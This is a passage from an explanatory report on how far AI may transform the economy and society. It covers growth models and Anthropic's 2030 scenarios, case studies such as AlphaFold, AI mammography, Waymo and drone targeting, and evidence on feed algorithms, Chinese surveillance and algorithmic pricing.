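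| Share of tasks that become free | Total output if effort on each remaining task is fixed | Total output if all workers move to the remaining tasks |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 30% | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| 50% | 2 | 4 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 |
| 99% | 100 | 10,000 |

The difference between the last two columns is the gain from moving people to new work. An accountant who loses a job to AI and never finds another adds nothing to that gain. These figures are upper limits because AI is not free. If half the tasks cost a tenth as much as before and workers moved, output would rise 2.3-fold instead of fourfold.

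The model limits how much partial automation can raise output, but does little to determine how fast output rises. A quadrupling of output adds about 3.5 percentage points to annual growth if it takes forty years, and about 15 if it takes ten. Growth can therefore be very fast for a short time even if AI can't do half the work in the economy.

The elasticity is uncertain too. Korinek and colleagues also use one half, but note that published estimates range from below one to above one. With an elasticity of 0.2, total output would rise only 2.4-fold if half the tasks could be done in unlimited amounts and their workers moved to the other half. With an elasticity above one, total output would have no limit, because unlimited output of some tasks could make up for the rest.

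As automated goods become cheaper, people usually spend a smaller share of their income on them, and the slow-improving parts of the economy make up more of the total, an effect economists call Baumol's cost disease. In one of Aghion and colleagues' simulations, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year. GDP growth settles at 2% a year, and workers still receive about two thirds of all income when machines do nearly everything. Automation can therefore continue almost to completion while growth stays ordinary.

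Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, think that much past growth came from partial automation. They calculate that if American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, they would have lost essentially all their growth in total factor productivity up to 2023. Machines improved quickly and people didn't, so the economy grew by moving tasks from people to machines. But when Jones and Tonetti simulate the future, output is only 4% higher by 2040 than it would have been at a constant growth rate, and 19% higher by 2060. In a seminar summarised in Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), they say that unlimited software would raise GDP by only about 2%, because software is about 2% of GDP.

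Jones and Tonetti call these numbers very preliminary, partly because they asked ChatGPT to estimate how many tasks firms had automated. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) adds that their data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from AI that can apply what it learns on one task to another. The simulation is therefore better evidence of what happens if automation continues roughly as before than of whether it will continue that way.

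### How growth could still become explosive

In the table above, going from 90% to 99% automation multiplies output by a hundred. In *Automation, Partial and Full*, Growiec explains that automating some steps of a job makes the worker more valuable as long as other steps still need a person. Once machines can do the last step, they replace the worker, and the shortage of human labor no longer limits output.

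An economy that could automate everything, including making more machines, would grow differently from a partly automated one. Suppose that each year machines produce goods worth half their own value, people reinvest 40% of those goods in new machines, and 5% of the machines wear out. The stock of machines and output would then both grow by 15% a year until land, energy or materials ran short. Better machines would raise the growth rate as well as the level of output.

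Automating research could also make growth explosive. New ideas are getting harder to find, and Korinek and colleagues assume that 1% more research eventually yields about 0.35% more ideas. If AI raises output by 1% and a fixed share of output goes to research, the extra research adds 0.35% to output. That funds more research, which adds another 0.12%, and so on, for a total gain of about 1.5%. Growth explodes only if each round is larger than the one before. This could happen if AI does the research, because ideas that improve AI would also increase the number or quality of researchers.

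However, research has its own bottlenecks. The published version of *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion and colleagues, finds that these bottlenecks can prevent explosive growth even when AI automates much of the work of finding ideas. AI already speeds up AI research considerably, but is much weaker at the parts that call for judgement.

Jones and Tonetti simulated three possible long-run outcomes. If machines eventually do everything, income becomes infinite in a finite time, so in practice something outside the model would have to stop the growth. If people always have to do a few tasks, growth eventually slows to the rate at which people get better at them. In the third case, workers keep a constant share of income. All three simulations look very similar for the next 75 years, so it would be hard to tell from ordinary growth figures which outcome is coming.

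### Anthropic's three scenarios

Korinek and colleagues combine both calculations in a model of the American economy up to the start of 2030. In the model, GDP would grow by 2% a year without AI. They do not assign probabilities to their scenarios.

| At the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Share of human work that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use AI for that work | 20% | 40% | 60% |
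| Share of all human work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Cost saving where they use it | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| Share of AI use that replaces a worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| Total factor productivity, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

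GDP rises by more than productivity because cheaper production makes it worthwhile to build more equipment. In the substantial scenario, the capital stock is almost 14% larger than it would be without AI. Acemoglu's 0.66% is a productivity gain, so comparing it with a GDP forecast exaggerates the disagreement. His figure is close to the productivity gain in Anthropic's modest scenario, though he expected the gain to take ten years rather than six.

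The scenarios differ mainly in how quickly people start using AI for their work. Korinek and colleagues' mid-2026 estimate of AI's share of human work is 1.4%. By 2030, that share would have to roughly triple to reach the modest scenario, grow about ninefold to reach the substantial one, and grow more than twentyfold to reach the extreme one. At its recent pace, AI's share of American work hours would nearly triple over those three and a half years. That fits the modest scenario, although surveys may miss the heaviest users.

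Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* describes objections from economists who read a draft, including Acemoglu. Some thought the extreme scenario was better treated as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what was already visible. More than one argued that the model might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress. Korinek and colleagues accept that their estimate of this effect is probably a lower bound. In their model, new ideas raise productivity but never automate anything, so it lacks the feedback loop behind most predictions of explosive growth. The model also leaves out rapid progress in robotics, which is the main reason it stops at 2030.

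### Five conditions for double-digit growth

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) expect AI's abilities to keep improving explosively, but think economic growth above 10% a year is extremely unlikely in the next ten to fifteen years. They suggest 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline and recommend considering the size of the economy before its growth rate. At 4.7% a year, an economy doubles in fifteen years, which would already be extraordinary. At 16.6%, it grows tenfold in fifteen years and a hundredfold in thirty.

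They accept that standard theory allows growth rates like the second one, but argue that five conditions would all have to hold:

1. AI automates work quickly and across the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on the things that AI has automated.
3. Somebody buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much of the economy's value.
5. AI automates research, and technology improves explosively.

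The best reply to the first condition is that automation may not have to be nearly complete. In Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, a model of the whole economy produces growth above 20% a year once AI has automated 30% of tasks, though growth above 30% requires automating 50–70%. The bottleneck model can produce similar growth, because automating 30% of tasks doubles output if the workers move to other tasks, and doubling in four years means growth of 19% a year. The disagreement is mainly over whether that much automation could happen in four years. So far few firms have reorganised their work around AI, which supports Moll and Imas's position.

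On the second condition, Moll and Imas point to messy jobs, services that people want from other people, and scarce physical inputs. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* replies that the elasticity stops mattering once human labour is no longer a bottleneck, so the arrival of general-purpose robots matters more. Robots could take over much physical work, but they would do less about the preference for human service or the scarcity of physical inputs. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) notes that AI can't create more land or natural resources.

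Anthropic's extreme scenario shows why the third condition is a worry. Capital income is 81% higher than it would be without AI, but total labour income is only 0.5% higher. Workers as a group would have hardly any more to spend, even though GDP would be a third larger. Owners of capital could spend their extra income or reinvest it, for example in data centres, and both would count towards GDP. But firms build data centres to sell something eventually. Rungcharoenkitkul (2026), in *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks*, warns that as investment takes up more of the economy, a shrinking consumer market could leave AI innovators with too little return.

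The fourth condition follows from the bottleneck model. Charles Jones, who worked on several of these models, argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that bottlenecks delay AI's benefits but may bring its dangers sooner. With an elasticity of one half, unlimited output from a service that makes up 2% of the economy raises total output by 2%, while losing nine tenths of that service lowers total output by about 15%. An AI that was superhuman only at software could therefore do far more economic harm if used for attacks than good if used productively. Whether attacks would prevent double-digit growth depends on how often they succeed and how quickly people repair the damage.

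The fifth condition seems too strict for a short burst of growth. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, GDP grows by 15.4% in a year while the stock of ideas grows by only 2.0%, up from 1.7%. Almost all the extra growth comes from automating existing work very quickly. Anthropic says that AI would probably have to improve itself to become that capable so soon, so the scenario still relies on automated research, but to make better AI. The condition is more plausible for growth that stays that high for decades, because an economy eventually runs out of existing work to automate.

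Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) considered nine objections to explosive growth, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and concluded that none decisively rules it out if AI can broadly substitute for human labour. Moll and Imas could accept that conclusion, because they are arguing about what is likely within fifteen years. They have bet that American GDP per person will grow by less than 15% in every year through 2033. They could win that bet and still be wrong about double-digit growth if, for example, GDP per person grew by 12% in 2032.

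### Whether people will want what AI makes cheap

The Cambridge economist Diane Coyle objects to work like Anthropic's for a different reason. In the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026), she complains that almost all such studies estimate how much more AI will let people produce, and few examine what people will want the extra output for. Economic value comes from meeting people's needs, and a problem that technology has solved soon stops driving growth. In the mid-nineteenth century, people had to work about three hours to buy an hour of comfortable reading light. By the late twentieth, they had to work less than half a second. Electricity generation is now only about 2% of British GDP and printing 0.5%, though the economy depends on both. Coyle expects AI's share to shrink in the same way, and value to move towards trust and human relationships.

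Economists already account for a technology's shrinking share of the economy through Baumol's cost disease, which is central to Aghion and colleagues' model. A small share also doesn't mean a technology contributed little, since electricity's share is small partly because electricity became so cheap.

Coyle's point about new wants is stronger. Korinek and colleagues let AI create new tasks for workers, but not new goods or services for consumers. An economist in the 1880s who treated electricity as a cheaper way to light rooms and turn shafts would have missed refrigerators and cinemas. AI could likewise lead to products nobody has thought to ask for, which would make the forecasts too low. Or people might spend most of their new income on things they want other people to provide, which would make the forecasts too high. Coyle estimates neither effect, so the criticism is a reason to trust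 all the forecasts less rather than to prefer a lower one.

### A light bulb, a dynamo or a microscope

Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, sort inventions by how long they raise productivity growth. Light bulbs made work easier and safer, but once every workplace had them, their direct effect on growth ended, though output stayed higher. The dynamo, which generates electricity, was a general purpose technology, so its effect on growth lasted longer. The microscope made research more productive. Baily and colleagues call such a tool an "invention of a method of invention" and expect it to raise growth for as long as it keeps research cheaper.

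"Generative AI at the Crossroads: Light Bulb, Dynamo, or Microscope?" (July 2025) finds substantial evidence that generative AI is both a general-purpose technology, like the dynamo, and a tool that improves research, like the microscope. It also warns that firms have historically taken a long time to absorb such technologies. The evidence that AI helps research has become much stronger since then, especially in mathematics and software, but slow steps such as clinical trials still limit how much this can add to growth.

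AI with a single use, like the light bulb, can permanently change one domain, which is the lowest of Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's three levels of transformation. To reach the middle level, as electricity did, AI would have to be more like the dynamo and raise productivity across most of the economy. Partial automation could plausibly do this. Growth of 4–5% a year would be more than enough, and slower growth would also count if it was pervasive and lasting.

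The top level, comparable to the industrial revolution, is harder to reach without something close to AGI. Korinek and colleagues estimate that about 62% of American workers are in cognitive occupations. If people kept doing the physical work, an AI that took over half of all work would have to do about 80% of cognitive work, and many people would call that AGI. With an elasticity of one half, an AI that did half of cognitive work, or about 30% of all work, could at most double output. Spread over twenty years, that would add 3.5 percentage points to annual growth, a faster rise than in the industrial revolution but a much shorter one.

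AI could bring growth to the top level without doing most jobs if it served as a research tool, as the microscope did. If it kept making research more productive, growth could stay high after the easily automated work had run out, even if people still did the nursing and building and ran most firms. RAND simulated a related choice between keeping AI as a tool that assists people and letting it act as an autonomous agent. With agents, the simulated economy grew an average of 3.8 percentage points a year faster between 2025 and 2045. That result assumes that developers solve the safety problems first, and it includes agents that reach or surpass AGI. It is therefore better evidence of why companies will want to go past partial automation than of how much growth partial automation can produce.

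## Specialised systems that have changed a single domain

Specialised systems have improved several fields, but people could undo most of those improvements fairly easily. The lowest of Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's three levels requires practically irreversible change in one domain. They call a change irreversible if its effects last, revoking it would be impossible or extremely costly, and it creates, destroys or impairs something that has no functional equivalent. The last condition is hard to meet for AI that does what people already do. If radiologists can read the same scans without the software, the software has a functional equivalent. The change must also have happened already, so forecasts don't count.

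### AlphaFold and the shapes of proteins

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Finding one shape by experiment can take months or years and cost \$100,000 or more. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) reports that biologists have found about 130,000 shapes this way since the 1970s, less than 0.1% of the proteins whose amino acid sequences they know. AlphaFold 2 predicts the shape from the sequence. Google DeepMind released the program and the first 365,000 predictions in July 2021, and predictions for more than 200 million proteins a year later.

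The Innovation Growth Lab, a research group, describes AlphaFold as "narrow" AI and lists three conditions that made its task suitable: the problem was slowing progress across a whole field, it had a great many possible answers, and biologists already had enough training data. Few problems in science meet all three conditions.

*AlphaFold* (Hassabis, Jumper and colleagues, 2025), DeepMind's own review, reports that more than 3 million researchers in over 190 countries have used AlphaFold's database of predicted protein structures, though that figure doesn't show how much they rely on it. *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers* (Sun, Choi and Yin, 2026) found that 20.5% of the experimental structures that biologists deposited in the main public archive in 2024 came from papers citing AlphaFold 2. Uptake followed an S-shaped curve, and the first eighteen months of data were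 enough to predict where it would level off. Structural biologists are a small group who do similar work, which probably makes their uptake easier to predict than that of firms in general.

AlphaFold has not replaced experiments. Hill and Stein found that laboratories deposited new experimental structures at about the same rate after July 2021 as before. One reason is that AlphaFold usually predicts a protein's default shape, while researchers often want to know its shape when it is bound to a drug or another protein. The predictions also contain errors. In a comparison of about 100 proteins that Hill and Stein cite, roughly 10% of the amino acids that AlphaFold had placed with very high confidence were meaningfully out of place. Specialists may also prefer to continue the work they trained for.

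AlphaFold has changed how researchers do experiments to determine protein shapes. In the most common method, they fire X-rays at a protein crystal and work backwards from the pattern to the shape. This is much easier if they can start from a similar shape, such as the known shape of a related protein. Before AlphaFold, researchers were about 40 percentage points less likely to use this shortcut for proteins without a known relative than for proteins with one. By early 2024 the gap was under 10 points, and more than half of the shortcuts for proteins without known relatives started from an AlphaFold prediction.

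Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science*, report a larger effect. Researchers who built on AlphaFold submitted 45% to 49% more experimental structures than others in the field, though they published only 2.5% more papers. The Innovation Growth Lab acknowledges that DeepMind supported the study. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson say they can't establish cause and effect, because productive laboratories may be quicker to adopt new tools. Their result is compatible with Hill and Stein's finding that the total number of structures stayed flat. If AlphaFold users account for a fifth of all structures and AlphaFold caused their whole advantage, the total would have risen by only about 7%, which is easy to miss.

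The best evidence that AlphaFold changed biology is a shift in which proteins people study. Hill and Stein looked at about 550,000 well-documented proteins, of which only about 8% had an experimental structure before 2021. AlphaFold's predictions added little to what biologists knew about these solved proteins but a great deal to what they knew about the rest. After the release, basic research on the previously unsolved proteins grew by 16% to 25% relative to the solved ones, and by 35% to 40% by 2024. For example, the biochemist Andrea Pauli's laboratory was studying how a protein on zebrafish eggs recognises sperm. AlphaFold's predicted structure for a sperm protein not previously linked to reproduction helped the team work out which three proteins act together in this process, and experiments then supported the idea.

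These percentages start from a low base, because the average solved protein had at least nine times as many papers as the average unsolved one. But Sun and colleagues found a shift in the same direction using a different measure. The share of experimental work on novel proteins had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year, but stopped falling after AlphaFold's release. By late 2024 it was 4.4 points above the old trend. The change was concentrated in papers that cited AlphaFold and in proteins with high-confidence AlphaFold predictions, so a general change in researchers' interests is an unlikely explanation.

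Nobody could realistically withdraw AlphaFold from use. EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database* offers more than 260 million predictions for free, and AlphaFold 2's code is public. If DeepMind withdrew everything, researchers would still have their copies. *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts* (Callaway and Naddaf, 2026) also describes a rival open atlas produced by another AI tool, ESMFold2. There is no functional equivalent without AI, since finding 200 million structures by experiment, at \$100,000 each, would cost \$20 trillion.

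### Rentosertib and the wait for trials

Many people hoped AlphaFold would lead quickly to new drugs. An early step in finding a drug is testing which small molecules stick to a protein involved in a disease. Hill and Stein looked at published tests of this kind from AlphaFold's first three years and found no shift towards the proteins whose structures it had newly predicted. Their estimate is imprecise, and drug companies keep much of this work secret. They think biologists may first have to find out what the proteins do and whether they matter in disease, which a protein's shape alone doesn't reveal.

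The Hong Kong-listed company Insilico Medicine used its own AI software for both of these early steps. The software picked out a protein called TNIK as a cause of the lung scarring in idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, an often fatal disease that existing drugs only slow down. It then designed a molecule, rentosertib, to block TNIK. Getting from the choice of target to a drug candidate took about 18 months, according to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*.

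After safety tests in healthy volunteers, researchers in China randomly assigned 71 patients to one of three doses of the drug or a placebo for twelve weeks. By the end, patients on the highest daily dose could breathe out 98.4 millilitres more air than at the start, while those on the placebo lost 20.3 millilitres. The result is promising, but with about 18 patients in each group, it is weak evidence that the drug works. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* lists liver damage among the rare side effects, which a trial this small can't measure well.

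On September 9, Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the first patient in the Phase 3 trial, the large test that regulators normally require before approval. According to Respiratory Therapy, the trial is due to enrol 320 patients at 47 centres and follow each for 52 weeks, because it mainly measures how fast lung capacity declines over a year. Better software can't shorten that year. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well. Even if AI had chosen the target and designed the molecule overnight, Insilico would have saved only 18 months, at most half of the time still to go.

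AI may also come to help by choosing drugs that are more likely to pass clinical trials. Most of the money spent on drug development goes to drugs that fail, so a higher success rate could matter more than faster design. Nobody can measure that rate from one drug that is still in trials. *AI Meets IPF*, in which Insilico's researchers described the twelve-week results, noted that no drug discovered with AI had yet come through clinical testing. AI has changed how some companies look for drugs, but it has not yet made a lasting change to medicine.

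### Breast screening in Sweden

In much of Europe, two radiologists read every screening mammogram. The largest randomised trial of AI in mammogram screening split about 106,000 Swedish women into two groups. In one group, two radiologists read each scan as usual. In the other, software scored each scan for risk, sent most scans to one radiologist and the riskiest to two, and marked suspicious areas. Interim results showed that this cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%, ecancer reported in January 2026.

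Gommers and colleagues published the full results that month in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. To judge a screening method, researchers also count "interval cancers", which doctors diagnose between screenings. Radiologists missed some of these at the earlier screening. Sensitivity is the share of all cancers in this period that screening caught.

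| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Screening with AI produced no more false alarms than screening without it. The rate of interval cancers was about 12% lower with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. The data are consistent with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise.

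AI made screening more sensitive, but how much this helps patients is still unclear. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, yet only 11 fewer turned up before the next screening. Most of the extra cancers would therefore have stayed unnoticed until at least the next round. Some would have grown into dangerous tumours, and finding them early may save lives, but others might never have caused harm and were treated unnecessarily. Later rounds of screening should help to show which was more common. For now, the strongest result is that one radiologist with AI can do most of the work of two without missing more cancers.

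Outside trials, the best record of use comes from Germany. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection* (Eisemann et al., 2025) covers 463,094 women at 12 breast-screening sites where radiologists could choose whether to use AI. They used it for 260,739 of the women (56%) and found more cancers in that group. That is substantial use for a medical product, but the sites had volunteered. Britain's government was more cautious, and in February 2025 it announced a trial with nearly 700,000 women before deciding on wider use. The failure of Epic's sepsis tool gives health services good reason to test first.

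A clinic that uses AI this way could return to two radiologists next month if it still employed enough of them. But if health services respond to the lighter workload by training fewer radiologists, in fifteen years they may be unable to go back, because a radiologist takes more than a decade to train. Staffing decisions would then have made the change irreversible, even if the software had not improved further.

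### Waymo's driverless cars

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. By November 2026 it was giving more than half a million rides a week. Waymo analysed over 270 million driverless miles up to June and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have been. Fortune reported these figures in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*.

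Waymo produced the comparison itself, and the result depends on which human drivers it counts as comparable, but only an enormous error in that choice could account for a gap of 82%. The cars have not driven far enough to tell whether they have fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. Americans die on the roads at a rate of a little over one per 100 million miles, so human drivers would have had only about three fatal crashes in the same 270 million miles.

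In November, several Waymo cars drove into a freeway construction closure in California, and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Nobody was hurt, and Waymo said there were no collisions. California barred the cars from freeways on November 11, and Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. By the end of the month it had also issued two safety recalls, one without a fix, according to Carscoops's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

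Every Waymo car runs much the same software, so if one misreads a road closure, the others may misread it the same way, whereas one human driver's mistake doesn't carry over to other drivers. This makes rare situations more dangerous for a fleet than its average record suggests. But one correction can also improve every car at once, which isn't possible with human drivers.

Waymo has improved travel for its passengers but has not yet changed road transport. Americans drive more than 3 trillion miles a year, so all of Waymo's driverless miles up to June amount to less than 0.01% of one year's driving. The improvement is also easy to reverse. After a decision by a single regulator in California, Waymo stopped its freeway service nationwide, and people took other cars. Reversing it would be much harder in a city where most residents had given up driving and the bus routes had closed.

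### Drones and targeting in war

In recent wars, AI has taken over particular steps in an attack. No army has yet shown that drone swarms can change war as much as nuclear weapons did, though Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone thought this possible.

In Ukraine, pilots steer most small attack drones by live video, and enemy jamming often breaks the radio link just before the drone arrives. Both sides have added software that locks onto a target the pilot has chosen and guides the drone over the last stretch. Kateryna Bondar (2025), in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, estimated that this guidance raises the share of drones that reach their target from 10–20% to 70–80%. An army would then need one or two drones for a target that used to take eight or nine. Wartime estimates are hard to check, and the gain must depend on the weather, the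 target and the amount of jamming.

Most of what drones have done to the war in Ukraine doesn't come from AI, though. Cheap drones with human pilots had already made it deadly to move vehicles or gather troops near the front. Both armies also avoid jamming without AI by flying drones that trail a thin optical cable in place of a radio link. The cable limits how far and how freely a drone can fly, so it is only a partial substitute.

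AI has also sped up the selection of military targets. In *'Lavender'* (2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine, Yuval Abraham reported that an Israeli system of that name had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. Intelligence officers told him that they often spent about 20 seconds on each person before approving a strike, although they knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence. If the officers' account is right, people were still formally in charge but did little of the checking. Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to supervise AI because mistakes are expensive for them, but this incentive is weaker in war, where most of the harm from a mistake falls on other people.

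Governments have discussed limits on autonomous weapons for years, and in December 2024, 166 states in the UN General Assembly voted for further talks. Russia was one of three that voted against. Verification would be difficult even if the main military powers agreed, because a drone that chooses its own target can look identical to a piloted one, and new software can turn one into the other. The treaty banning anti-personnel landmines is a discouraging precedent. Landmines are much easier to recognise, yet in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states moved to leave the treaty because they feared Russia. Rules on how armies use autonomous weapons, such as a minimum time for checking each target, may have better prospects than a ban, but outsiders would find it hard to tell whether armies were following them.

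### Which changes would last

AlphaFold most clearly passes the test of practical irreversibility, but its domain, structural biology, is only one field within one science. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone had whole sectors in mind, such as warfare and education. If change on that scale is required, one could reasonably say that no specialised system has reached even the lowest level.

War is the largest of the four domains, and the adoption of automated drone guidance is probably irreversible too. The parts are cheap, thousands of engineers know how to build it, and no army that expects to face these drones can ignore them in its planning. Whether AI has changed war enough to count as a transformation is less certain, because piloted drones caused so much of the change. In breast screening and driving, AI has only brought improvements, and the people in charge could still go back to the older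 methods.

These verdicts depend little on the size of the benefit. Waymo's safety record is probably the most impressive of the four results for the people it affects, but it is also the easiest to reverse, because one company runs every car and needs permission to do so. AlphaFold's predictions and drone software will last because anyone can copy them.

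## Whether harms from deployed systems build up

AI already in use causes harm, and the accumulative view holds that such harms compound until a society can't recover. Testing this view means checking whether the damage lasts, whether harms from different systems make each other worse, and whether they weaken the courts, press, voters and regulators that would otherwise repair the damage. Researchers have studied several kinds of system long enough to look for these effects, and most are specialised and far from general intelligence.

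### Social media feeds

A feed algorithm ranks posts, usually by how likely each user is to read or react to them. Critics have long blamed these algorithms for making people more extreme and more hostile to political opponents.

The largest experiments took place on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election, run by academics together with Meta, which owns both platforms. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave some users a feed that showed the newest posts first. More than 20,000 people took part on each platform. Over three months, people with the new feed spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, but their political attitudes and knowledge did not measurably change.

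A second experiment tested the idea that feeds trap people in echo chambers. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, studied 23,377 Facebook users. They cut the share of posts from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups to 36% for one group, compared with 54% for the other. This had no detectable effect on any of eight measures of attitudes, including hostility to the other party and belief in false claims. The study was large enough to rule out even small effects, of 0.12 standard deviations or more. In a third experiment, described by Princeton SPIA (2023), researchers removed all reshared posts from the feeds of about 23,000 users and again found no detectable effect on opinions.

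Meta's staff worked on these studies, but the academics controlled the analysis and Meta could not block publication. A more serious problem is that Facebook temporarily changed its algorithm around the election to limit false claims of voter fraud. For part of the study, Guess and colleagues were therefore comparing the newest-first feed with an algorithm that was stricter than usual.

The experiments also tested only what happens when people who are used to an algorithm lose it. If the algorithm had already changed their views, and the change lasted, switching it off would not reveal that change. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, tested switching the algorithm on as well as off. They paid 4,965 active American users of X to use either the algorithmic or the chronological feed, chosen at random, for seven weeks in the summer of 2023.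 About a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand. The table compares the people who switched in each direction with people who kept the feed they already had.

| Difference, in percentage points | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gives priority to issues that Republicans stress | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
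| Has no positive view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows conservative accounts | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the changes in the first column are statistically significant, but none of those in the second are. The second comparison included about three times as many people, so it would very probably have detected a reversal of the same size.

The last row suggests an explanation. The algorithm showed people more posts by conservative activists, and some people began to follow those accounts. They would still see the activists' posts after returning to the chronological feed. This makes the Meta results much weaker evidence that feeds have no political effect.

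Gauthier and colleagues did not switch the algorithm on and then off for the same people, though. Those who switched it off had mostly been using X's default setting, while those who switched it on had earlier chosen to avoid it, and the two groups may respond differently. The study also can't show how long the change lasts beyond seven weeks. It found no effect on party loyalty or hostility to the other side. A shift towards conservative views is also not a harm in itself, since a platform with other priorities could push people the other way. The worry is that a company could shift the opinions of millions of people by changing how it ranks posts, and that changing the ranking back would not reverse the shift.

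Feeds can affect hostility too, if the ranking targets it directly. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) moved hostile political posts up or down in the feeds of 1,256 X users for ten days during the 2024 election campaign. According to Northeastern University, people who saw more of these posts felt about two points cooler towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw fewer felt about two points warmer. So a platform could also use its ranking to repair some of the damage, although ten days is too short to show whether either change lasts.

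Leaving a platform altogether also has small effects. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* studied people who deactivated Facebook during the 2022 French election. It pooled its results with those of earlier studies and found that well-being improved by 0.05 standard deviations. People who left also knew less about the news.

All these experiments change the feeds of a few thousand people in a country where 231 million used Facebook every month in 2020. If politicians write angrier posts because angry posts spread further, everyone in the experiment is exposed to the result, whichever feed they have, so the experiments would miss the effect. Algorithmic feeds might also have this kind of effect by weakening the press, which helps to expose other harms. Gauthier and colleagues found that posts from news organisations made up 27% of the chronological feed but 11% of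 the algorithmic one. They did not test whether this weakened news organisations, and people followed as many of them as before.

The evidence shows that a feed can shift some political opinions slightly, and suggests that the shift can persist after the algorithm is turned off. Whether feeds have made whole societies more divided is still in dispute.

### Facial recognition and protest in China

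Surveillance could do more lasting damage, because a government can use it against the people who object to it. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues looked for evidence of this in China. They collected news reports of 9,267 protests, public demands and threats between 2014 and 2020, then searched nearly three million government contracts for purchases by police and other security agencies from facial recognition companies.

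Security agencies bought more facial recognition in the quarter after local unrest, with purchases rising by about 0.2 standard deviations for each standard deviation increase in unrest. To check that the unrest caused the purchases, Beraja and colleagues used the weather, which affects whether people protest but gives officials no other obvious reason to buy surveillance software. This method gave a larger effect. The same agencies also bought more high-resolution cameras. Police forces that acquired AI went on to hire fewer officers and put more of the new ones in desk jobs.

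The purchases also seem to have reduced unrest. Some weather makes unrest more likely, but it had less effect in places that had already bought a lot of facial recognition. One standard deviation more of the technology reduced the weather's effect by about a quarter, though the data are compatible with anything from almost no reduction to about a half. Where agencies had also bought cameras, the reduction was about half. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no clear difference.

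The companies gained too. In the two years after winning their first security contract in a place with recent unrest, they released about ten more software products than they otherwise would have, an increase of nearly half. Many of these were for commercial customers. The companies also became three times as likely to start exporting.

Beraja and colleagues conclude that autocracy and AI innovation can reinforce each other. Their evidence for the separate links is stronger than their evidence for a complete loop. If unrest leads to purchases and purchases reduce unrest, officials eventually have less reason to buy, so that part of the process should level off. The loop grows only if contracts lead to better surveillance, which makes the government harder to challenge. Beraja and colleagues show that contracts led to more products, but not that those products made later repression more effective.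 They also don't think AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

This study is still the best evidence that a deployed system can weaken the means of correcting it. Protest is one of the few ways Chinese citizens can object to what officials do, and the central government can learn from reports of local unrest about problems that local officials would rather hide. The fall in police hiring is also a small step towards what Kulveit and colleagues fear, a state that needs fewer people to enforce its orders. But China was an autocracy long before it had facial recognition, so the study shows AI strengthening existing control and doesn't show that AI could turn a democracy into an autocracy.

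### Pricing software at German petrol stations

Pricing software can harm customers without anyone intending it. A petrol station that undercuts its rivals normally wins some of their customers, which keeps prices down. If the rivals' software matches every cut within minutes, the station gains nothing by cutting. Prices can then stay high without any agreement between the stations.

Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, tested this in Germany, where such software became widely available in 2017. No public record shows which gas stations use it, so they looked for sudden changes in how often a station changed its prices and in how it responded to its rivals, the oil price and the weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these four changed within four weeks. About 20% of stations met this test, mostly in the summer of 2017.

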